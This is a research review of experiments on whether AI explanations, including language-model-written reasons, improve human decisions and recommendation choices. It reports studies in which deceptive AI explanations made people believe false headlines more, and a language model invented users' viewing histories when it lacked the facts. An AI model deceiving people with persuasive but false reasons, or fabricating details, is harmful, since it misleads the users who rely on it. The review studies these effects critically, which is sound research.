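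In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues also compared no advice, advice alone and explained advice. The advice tended to help people choose between two options, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

Online workers have little at stake, so Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real transactions from an online retailer. Half were fraudulent, and all had inconclusive scores from the retailer's fraud model. The explanations listed the six most influential facts in plain language, coloured red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

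| What the analysts saw | Correct | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and the model's score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (a method for decision trees) | 56.5% | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts faster but significantly less accurate. The explanations seem to have restored much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three differed significantly from the score alone, and none did better than the data alone. Jesus and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The analysts also saw the data-only cases first and the explained cases last, so practice may account for some of the recovery.

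Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that combine the results of many such experiments. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI advice improves people's performance but found no additional effect from explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

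The two findings are compatible. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone and 72% of the time with advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. The advice helped, but the person would have done better by accepting all of it. The first meta-analysis predates GPT-4 and later models, so it could not include the fluent, case-specific reasons these models write.

### Used-car prices: more agreement, no better judgement

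Mishra and colleagues tested reasons of this newer kind with 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each person looked at 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, which was right for 75% of the listings.

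Half of the participants saw a short written reason with the advice. In a separate split, half saw only the overall verdict, while the other half also saw what GPT-5.1 had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The table shows the effect of the written reasons, averaged over both displays.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
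| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

People followed right advice more often when it came with a reason, and the increase was statistically significant. They also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that drop was not significant. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, which narrowly passed the preregistered one-sided test. The odds of a correct decision were 1.16 times as high with a reason (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33).

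#### How accuracy can rise without better discrimination

Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If 75 of every 100 pieces of advice are right, people make 3.75 more correct decisions on those 75 cases and 1.25 fewer on the other 25. Their accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The same change in behaviour would have no effect on accuracy if the system were right half the time, and would lower it by 2.5 points if the system were right a quarter of the time.

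In general, the change in accuracy is

p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the increase in following right advice, and b is the increase in following wrong advice. For the used cars this gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that people can do well with an accurate system by simply complying with it, and argues that such reliance is not appropriate. In the used-car experiment, a participant who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%, well above the average in any group.

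Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the measured increases for right advice (4.7 points) and wrong advice (2.3 points), so the result is not clear evidence that the reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong. They conclude that the reasons made people more willing to agree. The estimate for wrong advice is less precise because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, and the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm in those cases.

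The combined effect of reasons and separate assessments is clearer. People given both were 9.6 points more likely to follow right advice than people given neither, and 8.4 points more likely to follow wrong advice. That is close to the result expected if they had simply agreed with GPT-5.1 more often, whatever it advised.

#### Agreement as false reassurance

The separate assessments were also harmful, significantly reducing how often people overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The whole drop came from listings where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. For those listings, people who could see the agreement overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who could not.

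The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In everyday use, agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, and relying on it would then be more reasonable.

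Mishra and colleagues suggest that the added material described how the system reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. GPT-5.1 could only discuss photographs and specifications that the participant could already see. A reason such as "low mileage and good condition justify the price" is no help to someone who doesn't know what similar cars cost.

### What text adds to other explanations

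In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons with highlighting. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a verdict that was right in 80% of cases. Each participant judged 20 cases in each of five conditions: no advice, the verdict alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with highlighted phrases, and the verdict with both.

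| | Tutors: verdict only | Tutors: with written reason | Others: verdict only | Others: with written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the advice was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Wrong when the advice was right | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Correct overall | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per case | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Across the conditions, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced under-reliance, while highlighting did neither. Accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer. The first row includes some errors that people would have made anyway, since both groups, without advice, were wrong on slightly more than half of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong.

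The trained tutors overrode more of GPT-4's advice than the other participants did, whether it was right or wrong. This helped them avoid some of GPT-4's mistakes, but because most of the advice was right, it also made them less accurate overall.

Text explanations also changed people's minds in an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Participants predicted whether a university student would graduate or drop out, saw a system's prediction, and then decided again. Of the 283 people in the analysis, some received no explanation, and the others received the same kind of feature attribution, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

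When the system contradicted the first answer of people with no AI experience, those who read the text switched to the system's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience did better with the same text, switching in 51.1% of cases where the system was right and 36.9% where it was wrong.

This evidence is weaker than that from the used-car experiment. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and looked for these patterns afterwards. They also tested highlighting and unexplained advice in a first round, then the text and the bar chart in a second round with a new prediction model. The change of model could account for part of the difference between text and no explanation.

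The second round also tested whether people read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. They were not careless about the task, since people who decided within two seconds were as accurate as those who took longer. The system agreed with everyone's first answer in the case with the hidden instruction, and people generally spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them.

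Many people may read an explanation only when the advice surprises them. If so, explanations offer little protection when the person and the system make the same mistake.

### Clinicians and convincing mistakes

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors, who are trained to recognise bad medical reasons, resist them in AI advice. The study had 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with AI advice explained by heat maps, text or both. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding heat maps to the text reduced it. Explanations were also more useful when their factual accuracy matched the correctness of the advice, since a wrong diagnosis does less damage if the doctor can see an error in the reason given for it.

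Mishra and colleagues cite work on medical images in which visual annotations and more detailed outputs mainly helped people with less expertise. One of these studies, by Gaube and colleagues (2023), found that correct explained advice on X-rays benefited physicians who were not specialists in reading them. The result does not show how well these physicians would have resisted incorrect advice. Clinicians in another study accepted an AI system's individual findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, apparently preferring evidence they could weigh for themselves.

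Experiments can also attach a deliberately misleading reason to a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues did this when they wrote arguments for wrong exam answers, though their purpose was to imitate a fluent system that is sometimes mistaken. Danry and colleagues (2024) studied deception directly, using news headlines that an AI system labelled as true or false. An incorrect label with a deceptive explanation increased belief in false headlines more than an incorrect label alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. They were less persuasive when the reason did not logically support the label, which suggests that readers can detect a bad argument more easily than a false fact.

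Explanations can also mislead people when they aren't meant to deceive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or search results. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with explanations worked faster. But that group relied too much on explanations that were wrong, as people did with GPT-4o's narratives in the dog-breed experiment.

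Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2023) in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and wrong text and wrong visuals together misled people further. People were more likely to question the AI when the text and visuals conflicted. This may be why heat maps helped the clinicians in Kayser's study, since they gave the clinicians a second explanation to compare with the first.

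When the advice was right but the reason for it was flawed, however, most of Morrison's participants tried to reconcile the two and did not doubt the advice. This kept them from rejecting a correct answer, but it would also keep a developer or an auditor from noticing that a system was right for the wrong reason.

### Reasons that make an answer easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a set of five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) make a good case that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will skip it and accept the advice.

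Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants work with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. A marked route is easy to check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding the route without help takes much longer, especially in a large maze. Over-reliance on the AI changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money people could earn for a correct answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit partly because their explanations did not save people enough effort.

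Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from a review of earlier experiments, but are less hopeful about how widely it applies. They think most decision tasks do not allow easy checking, whatever the method of explanation. A maze contains everything needed to confirm the answer, whereas nobody can know on the day of a loan application whether the applicant will repay. A reason such as "two missed payments" draws the loan officer's attention to a relevant fact, but it cannot show that the prediction is correct.

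Comments from participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* fit this account. Among the people who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those who judged reviews used them to check the classifier, compared with 2% of those who answered exam questions. A person can quickly see whether a highlighted phrase is positive, but checking a two-sentence argument about a logic problem is nearly as hard as solving the problem.

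#### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 participants check a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a wind turbine never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to read two short documents that the model had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

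One group read reasons for the verdict. A second group read reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. The model was right about four of the eight claims.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
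| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The experiment has no separate accuracy score, but a decision can be counted as correct if the participant used a right verdict or asked for more research on a wrong one. By that measure, the three groups were correct in 68.3%, 69.6% and 68.7% of cases. Participants rated the reasons for the verdict as significantly more useful than the restatement, but they did not judge the claims noticeably better when given the reasons.

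Warren and colleagues point out that the written reasons also did not increase over-reliance, unlike those in several earlier studies. They say this was likely because the evidence was accessible. All but three participants opened at least one document, whereas people in earlier studies with links to outside sources followed the links between 10% and 28% of the time. Some participants wrote that comparing the reason with the documents had helped them find errors in the model's logic.

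The design cannot confirm this explanation, because every group had the evidence. Testing it would require a fourth group with written reasons but no documents. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of the reasons but could have missed a small one. Use of wrong verdicts was 4 points higher when people saw reasons for the verdict, which is about the size of the effects in the used-car experiment.

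Far fewer people opened all the evidence when they were given reasons, so the reasons also replaced some of the checking. This did no measurable harm here, where the documents were short and the reasons quoted or summarised them. Selective quotation from a long report would be harder to notice.

In a further analysis of the same experiment, Sun reports that people accepted the model's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% when they had not. The evidence may have made them more critical, but it is equally possible that they turned to it when they already doubted the verdict, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

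### Remedies and what they cost

#### Answering first

One way to stop people from accepting advice too quickly is to make them commit to an answer before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which force people to think. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less. The designs also take more effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that people who are less inclined towards effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely, so the people who most need these designs may like them least.

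Answering first can also make people stubborn. In an experiment on medical images by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), participants who gave their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. This helps people resist wrong advice, but it can also keep them from accepting correct advice. Across all conditions in Spillner's study, people who started with a wrong answer accepted the system's correction only 48% of the time.

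In Green and Chen's (2019) study of ethical decisions, people and AI performed better together when people answered before seeing the AI's advice. With a very accurate system, the same procedure could lower accuracy by making people reject good advice. Its net effect therefore depends on how often the advice is right, as does the effect of giving reasons that make people more likely to agree with the advice.

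#### Giving reasons on both sides

Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for the system's two most likely answers. In their pilot study, this reduced over-reliance compared with explaining only the recommended answer, but people did slightly worse when the recommendation was right.

The researchers then tested an adaptive version that explained only the recommended answer when the classifier was confident and both answers when it was not. People became less likely to agree with uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, even when one of the researchers selected the phrases for the explanations by hand.

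The classifier was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was above the threshold and on 18 of the 25 (72%) below it. If people became more doubtful of all the low-confidence advice, they would reject more right answers than wrong ones, unless they could tell which seven were wrong. The one error above the threshold came with no warning.

Si and colleagues applied the same idea to fact-checking by having a language model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people did not do significantly better than those who only read search results. Combining explanations with search results was no improvement over search results alone. A balanced summary may add little when the evidence is available and short enough to read.

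#### Showing inconsistencies

According to Mishra and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Most other remedies lack this selective effect. It depends on inconsistencies appearing more often in wrong answers and on readers noticing them. A writing process that removes contradictions, as a language model asked for a coherent story might do, would also remove this reason to doubt the explanation.

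Other kinds of disagreement were less helpful. In the used-car experiment, when the photographs and specifications of a listing led to different verdicts, people overrode about 46% of wrong advice, whether or not they could see the conflict. Each reason supported its own verdict, and none explained why the two differed. In a study by Lu and colleagues, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI's advice made people rely less on the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Reingold and colleagues found that explaining each model's verdict, as well as showing that the models disagreed, could increase over-reliance.

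Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, to avoid falsely reassuring people when they agree. They also suggest telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. No experiment has tested either idea, and both would work only if conflicts are more common when the system is wrong.

#### Listing sources and admitting doubt

Sources seem to help even when people do not read them. Warren and colleagues describe another result from Kim's group, in which participants over-relied less on answers that linked to sources, although they opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen accurate sources from credible outlets. A language model that lists weak or invented sources could seem just as credible, and few readers would find out.

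Kim and colleagues also tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which reduced over-reliance on a language model's answers. A confidence score is a more precise version of the same warning and takes almost no time to read. In the beer-review task, people who had only the advice and a confidence score did better than the classifier alone or unaided people. Bansal and colleagues had first adjusted the scores to match how often the classifier was right.

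Without that match, a confidence score still influences people but gives them no useful information. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The researchers had selected the claims so that half of the verdicts at each level were wrong, so the percentage could not help anyone decide which verdicts to use. This design also put the written reasons for uncertainty at a disadvantage, because they explained a number unrelated to whether the verdict was right.

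## Studies of people using explained recommendations

In the experiments on advice, the researchers knew the right answer in every case, such as whether a car's price was reasonable. No recommendation is right for everyone, because it depends on whether the person enjoys the item. If an explanation persuades two people with the same viewing history to watch *The Martian*, one might enjoy it and the other might not.

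Researchers ask people to rate the explanations, record what people choose, or find out later whether they liked what they chose. Ratings are the easiest to collect, but they only record people's impressions. Choices show what people do, but a misleading explanation can persuade people to click as easily as an honest one. Later satisfaction comes closest to showing whether people chose well, but researchers have to wait for it and can measure it only for items that people tried. It therefore misses cases where a poor explanation led someone to skip a film they would have liked.

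### Promotion or satisfaction

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl ran one of the first experiments on explained recommendations in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They showed users of a film recommender 21 kinds of explanation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. According to Manderlier and colleagues, simple explanations, such as a chart of other users' ratings or a statement of the system's past accuracy, were more persuasive than abstract ones. Because users were asked only about wanting to see the film, a high score could mean either that an explanation informed them well or that it advertised the film well.

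Bilgic and Mooney separated these two possibilities in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005), using a book recommender. Their test has four steps:

1. The system picks a book for the reader.
2. The reader sees the explanation without the title or author, and rates how much they expect to like the book.
3. The reader finds out which book it is, tries it and rates it again.
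4. The researchers subtract the second rating from the first.

The explanation oversold the book if the result is positive and undersold it if the result is negative. The film scores described earlier use the same idea, comparing ratings before and after a trailer.

The ratings below are made up. They show what three explanation styles might lead a reader to expect of the same three books.

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Average error |
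|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after trying the book | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Expected with style A | 5 | 5 | 5 | +2 |
| Expected with style B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected with style C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Style A would sell the most books and disappoint the most readers. Styles B and C both have an average error of zero, but only B helps the reader choose, because C creates the same expectation for every book. Researchers therefore also need to check whether people end up preferring the books they expected to prefer.

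Bilgic and Mooney found that a chart of similar users' ratings, the kind of explanation that had done so well in the earlier experiment, led people to expect to like books more than they did. People judged books more accurately when the explanation gave keywords about the book's content or listed the books they had rated that most influenced the recommendation. One likely reason is that this type of system recommends books because similar users liked them, so the chart looks favourable for almost every recommended book.

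This test also has limits. Participants could not read several books during an experiment, so they "tried" each one by reading about it on an online bookshop's pages, which are partly advertising. Testing only recommended items also favors enthusiastic texts. A good recommender mostly picks things the user will like, so a text that praises everything will usually be right. Researchers can avoid this by explaining items picked at random, some of which should get a discouraging text.

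### Film explanations from a readable model

Manderlier and colleagues asked people about explanations for the recommender described earlier, which treats each viewer as a mixture of user types. They recruited 440 students and staff at a French-speaking Belgian university, who each rated 10 films from a set of 100. Of the participants, 326 then judged three films that the system recommended to them.

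One of the four groups of participants saw only a synopsis of each film. The other three also saw a text written by a language model. The text was based on the user types for one group, on films the participant had rated highly for another, and on both for the third. A text based on user types might recommend *Jurassic Park* for its action and its reflections on human ambition. One based on the participant's ratings might compare *The Martian* with *Interstellar*.

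The four groups' opinions of the recommended films did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), so the explanations had no detectable effect on how appealing people found them. The explanations could have had only a small effect, because the researchers had chosen popular films and everyone could read the synopsis. Nobody rated the films again after watching them, so the study does not show whether the explanations gave people accurate expectations.

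The three groups with explanations also rated how much they agreed with seven statements. The median answer was 4 out of 5 for every statement in every group, but the answers differed in some ways between the types of text.

| The explanation helps me, or makes me... | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| understand why the system recommended this film | film history above user types |
| understand broadly how the system works | film history above user types |
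| make an informed decision about whether I will like the film | combined text below both others |
| determine whether I would like the film | combined text below film history |
| more likely to watch the film | none |
| trust the system more | none |
| satisfied with the explanation overall | combined text below both others |

All of these differences were small or negligible. In the second row, people rated the texts based on film history, which named familiar films, slightly higher than the texts based on user types. This is still remarkable because the texts based on film history do not reflect how this recommender works. The texts based on user types were also incomplete, since they left out the calculation.

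Participants' comments help explain the scores. Several said that the texts based on user types were so vague that they could apply to any film or user. The texts based on film history repeated the same titles because the system had only ten ratings from each person. Readers of the combined texts often could not see what the recommended film had in common with the films it was supposed to resemble. When the connections were weak, adding more information made the explanation less satisfying.

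People who read an explanation generally agreed that it made them more likely to watch the film. The group without explanations could not answer that question, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. Manderlier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2023), in which reading an explanation barely changed people's ratings of items unless the explanation came from their peers.

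Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, did find a difference in persuasion. In their online experiment with 759 people, texts that a language model had tailored to the viewer's context strengthened the intention to watch a film more than generic texts did. This is compatible with the Belgian result, since all three Belgian texts used something about the viewer. Intention to watch also measures how well a text promotes a film, and a viewer may act on that intention and regret it.

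### Invented reasons and high ratings

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested how ratings change when the writer of an explanation lacks the facts, in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. Their recommender finds films by following paths through a knowledge graph, such as one from *Interstellar* through the drama genre to *Dark Water*. The path is therefore a short, factual account of how the system reached the film.

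A language model, gpt-oss 120b, then wrote explanations for 989 recommendations. It always received the film's title. The researchers combined four other pieces of information in 18 different ways:

- the reader's expertise (a layperson, someone who knows about recommenders, or not stated);
- up to 20 films from the viewer's history, with short summaries;
- the path, with or without a description of how the recommender works;
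- an instruction that the explanation should make the system more transparent.

Two of the researchers checked 180 of the texts. When the prompt contained no information about the viewer's preferences, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. When the prompt contained both the viewing history and the description of the recommender, the model used the path and ignored the rest of the history. Two other language models did the same.

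#### What people preferred

The researchers chose 20 explanations from each of five prompt designs and analysed ratings from 216 people, after excluding 18 others who failed attention checks. Each person read eight explanations from one design and rated six statements about each, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", on a scale from 1 to 5. The 14 language models rated the same statements.

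| What the writer received besides the title | Average rating by people | Average rating by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path through the knowledge graph | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to texts whose writer had no information about the viewer or the system and had to invent details about both, and the lowest to the only texts based on how the system had found the film.

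The gap at the bottom of the ranking matters more than the order at the top, where the first two designs differ by only 0.06 and Wardatzky and colleagues call the differences among the top four small. The result shows that invented content did not lower ratings and that a short factual sentence did worse than a longer, less factual text, but it does not show that people prefer invention to fact.

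Length may account for much of that gap. The texts based on the path averaged about 28 words in a single sentence, and longer explanations generally received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for language models). Texts that were harder to read also received higher ratings (the correlation with a standard reading-ease score was −0.31 for people and −0.53 for language models). Longer texts may also be harder to read, so these correlations do not separate the effects of length and difficulty. A fairer test would allow the texts based on the path to be as long as the others.

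The participants would also have struggled to notice invented statements, because they judged recommendations meant for someone else. A person who reads "you love slow-burning mysteries" about their own account may know at once that it is false. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge this, but an invented statement about the system would still be hard to spot, because few viewers know whether a recommender uses genres, other people's ratings or something else.

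Both people and language models rated texts as more transparent when the writer had been told to aim for transparency. But in the two designs with this instruction that people rated, the writer knew nothing about how the recommender worked. The instruction seems to have made the texts sound open without explaining the recommender, and the ratings show that readers could tell little about how transparent a text really was.

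Of the six statements, people agreed most (3.78 on average) that the explanation would help them identify when recommendations are wrong. Their answers to this statement closely followed their answers to the others, which suggests that they gave a general impression of each text and did not separately consider whether it would help them catch an error. The language models agreed much less with this statement. Their answers may be more sensible here, since an invented account of a system does not help people find its faults.

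#### How far people agreed with one another

Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. For the five groups of people, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11.

Two raters can use a scale differently and still put explanations in the same order, so the researchers also calculated Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of explanation pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average across pairs of raters was between 0.08 and 0.24, depending on the group. A tau of 0.24 means that two raters agreed on the order of about 62% of explanation pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

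An average over many raters can still be informative when individuals disagree this much, which is how the researchers could find significant differences between the five designs. But the average is a poor predictor of what the next reader will think. About 17 people rated each explanation, and a service that asked only two or three would mostly learn about those people's tastes. The disagreement also makes it doubtful that one wording is best for everybody.

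#### Language models as stand-ins for readers

The 14 language models produced almost nine million ratings across all 18 designs. They also disagreed about the exact scores. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was highest for the quality of the recommended film, at 0.30, and was zero or lower for whether the explanation would expose wrong recommendations. They agreed much more about order, with an average tau of 0.66, which means they ordered about 83% of pairs the same way.

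The judges' ratings were not very stable. When Wardatzky and colleagues repeated each rating five times with a little randomness, eight of the 14 models gave identical answers in fewer than half of the cases. The explanations also influenced how the models rated the films. DeepSeek's average rating of the recommendations' quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 for the same films, depending on the prompt design.

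Larger models tended to match people better. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest, with an alpha of 0.45 and a tau of 0.41. Both figures are higher than those between pairs of people, presumably because Grok was compared with the average of many people's ratings, in which individual tastes partly cancel out. A tau of 0.41 means that Grok would put about 70% of pairs of items in the same order as the average rating.

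Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large models to shortlist designs for people to test. This is a reasonable way to save money, but both the models and the people would have put the one factual design last. The researchers therefore recommend checking the facts separately. This should be fairly easy with this recommender, because a program could compare the films and genres named in the text with those in the path.

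### Live tests on working services

Most studies of recommendation explanations ask people about their perceptions, and Wardatzky and colleagues note that researchers only occasionally test explanations in a running system. In such a test, called an A/B test, a service randomly divides its users into groups, shows each group a different version and compares what they do. Users make choices with their own time and money, which removes many of the doubts about paid raters. However, the service records only what users do on it, and *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey of the field, points out that this makes it easier to measure whether an explanation persuades users than whether it helps them in other ways.

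#### Music and shopping

The largest reported effect is for music recommendations. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) says that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when Spotify explained why it had recommended it. Llama is Meta's own language model, so the article is partly an advertisement. A more cautious summary by the software company ZenML puts the increase at up to four times in some cases, with the strongest effect for niche content that listeners did not already know.

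The increase in clicks does not show whether listeners finished the song, saved it or skipped it after ten seconds. A sentence about an unfamiliar artist plausibly helps a listener decide whether to try a song, but the service and the artist also want clicks, and explanations that oversold every artist could have produced the same increase.

*Explainable Recommendation* describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers counted how often users clicked on recommended products and how often they added them to their carts. They also measured effectiveness by how often users' decisions agreed with the system's recommendations. All three measures track whether users accept recommendations, but a shopper who follows a bad recommendation raises the agreement rate as much as one who follows a good one. Returned goods or later reviews would be better evidence of whether the explanation helped the buyer.

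#### Films and series on Netflix

The largest test by number of people is from Netflix. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, compared explained recommendations with unexplained ones for five weeks among tens of millions of members who used the mobile app. The explanations linked a recommended title to one the member had watched, for instance by describing a holiday romance and comparing it to *My Secret Santa*.

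Netflix used a language model to write the texts and other language models to check each one against three criteria, which the company keeps confidential. If a text failed, the first model was given the reason and tried again, up to three times, and the system dropped any text that still failed. Human raters reviewed about 300 texts a week and still found problems that the criteria missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians who had similar labels but very different cultural backgrounds.

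Kong and colleagues are clear that passing these checks does not prove that explanations improve anything for members, which is why they ran the live test. It found two statistically significant changes:

- members' viewing of titles they had not watched before rose by 0.2%;
- the number of sessions in which a member successfully found something to play rose by 0.3%.

Both are relative increases. If 600 of every 1,000 sessions had ended in a successful play without explanations, about 602 would have done so with them. The change is tiny for any one member, but across tens of millions of people it adds up to many more sessions in which someone found something to watch.

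This is the best evidence among the live tests that explanations can benefit users, because people open the app to find something to watch. It is still indirect. Kong and colleagues report only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery, and these do not include whether members enjoyed or finished the new titles. More viewing also benefits Netflix, whose interests only partly overlap with its members'.

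The test also compared the explanations with no explanation at all, so it cannot show which part of the text mattered. A line that only described the film, without referring to the member's history, might have worked as well. The system writes each text for a title rather than a particular member, and a separate model then picks the text that best fits each member. The reference to *My Secret Santa* may therefore be useful as a description even if that film had little to do with the ranking.

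#### News on Blendle

Ter Hoeve (2017) studied whether readers of the Dutch news service Blendle wanted explanations for their personal selection of articles, and whether they would open more articles with them. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that readers in a survey preferred to have explanations but did not mind which kind. It also reports that, in a live test, readers who got explanations did not open significantly more articles than those who did not.

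The readers may have wanted to know why an article was in their selection without wanting to read more articles, and a click count would not measure that benefit. The gap between the survey and the live test therefore does not mean that they were wrong about what they wanted.

The second test compared true reasons with merely plausible ones. Blendle gave reasons such as "because you seem to like longer articles", which it found by comparing an article's properties with the reader's habits. Such a reason could fit the reader well without having affected the ranking. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that changes each input to the ranking, checks how much the order of the articles changes, and gives the input with the largest effect as the reason.

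For 14 days, half of the readers with a personal selection received the old reasons and half received the new ones. The two groups read about the same number of articles. Readers opened an article within two minutes of seeing a reason 12.1% of the time with the old reasons and 11.6% of the time with the new ones. The difference was not significant.

ter Hoeve and colleagues had not set out to make people read more. They wanted to know whether a service could switch to faithful reasons without losing readers, and the result suggests that it can. This is useful to know, because a company might otherwise keep its plausible reasons for fear of the cost. But the experiment was a weak test of what reasons do to readers, since few people looked at them. The number of reasons that readers viewed was only about 3.5% of the number of articles they read.

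The new reasons included only inputs that had raised an article's position, because the researchers thought readers would be confused to learn that they were seeing an article despite disliking its topic. But a reader who wanted to correct the system would have found that information useful.

Blendle's readers could buy single articles and ask for a refund if an article disappointed them, which gave Blendle an unusually good way to measure later satisfaction. Comparing refund rates would have come close to a live version of Bilgic and Mooney's test, because an explanation that oversells articles should lead to more refunds. ter Hoeve and colleagues compared how much people read and when they looked at the reasons, but not how often they asked for refunds.

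#### Education

Learning platforms, unlike entertainment services, can test what a student knows after following a recommendation, but much of the research has looked at attitudes. Manderlier and colleagues cite a study by Ooge and colleagues (2022), in which explanations of every type increased adolescents' trust in an educational system's recommendations. Greater trust may persuade a student to attempt an exercise, but the student benefits only if the exercise suits their level. A platform could check whether explanations help students learn by comparing the later test scores of students who received them with those of students who did not.

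## Audits of the reasons platforms give for advertisements and posts

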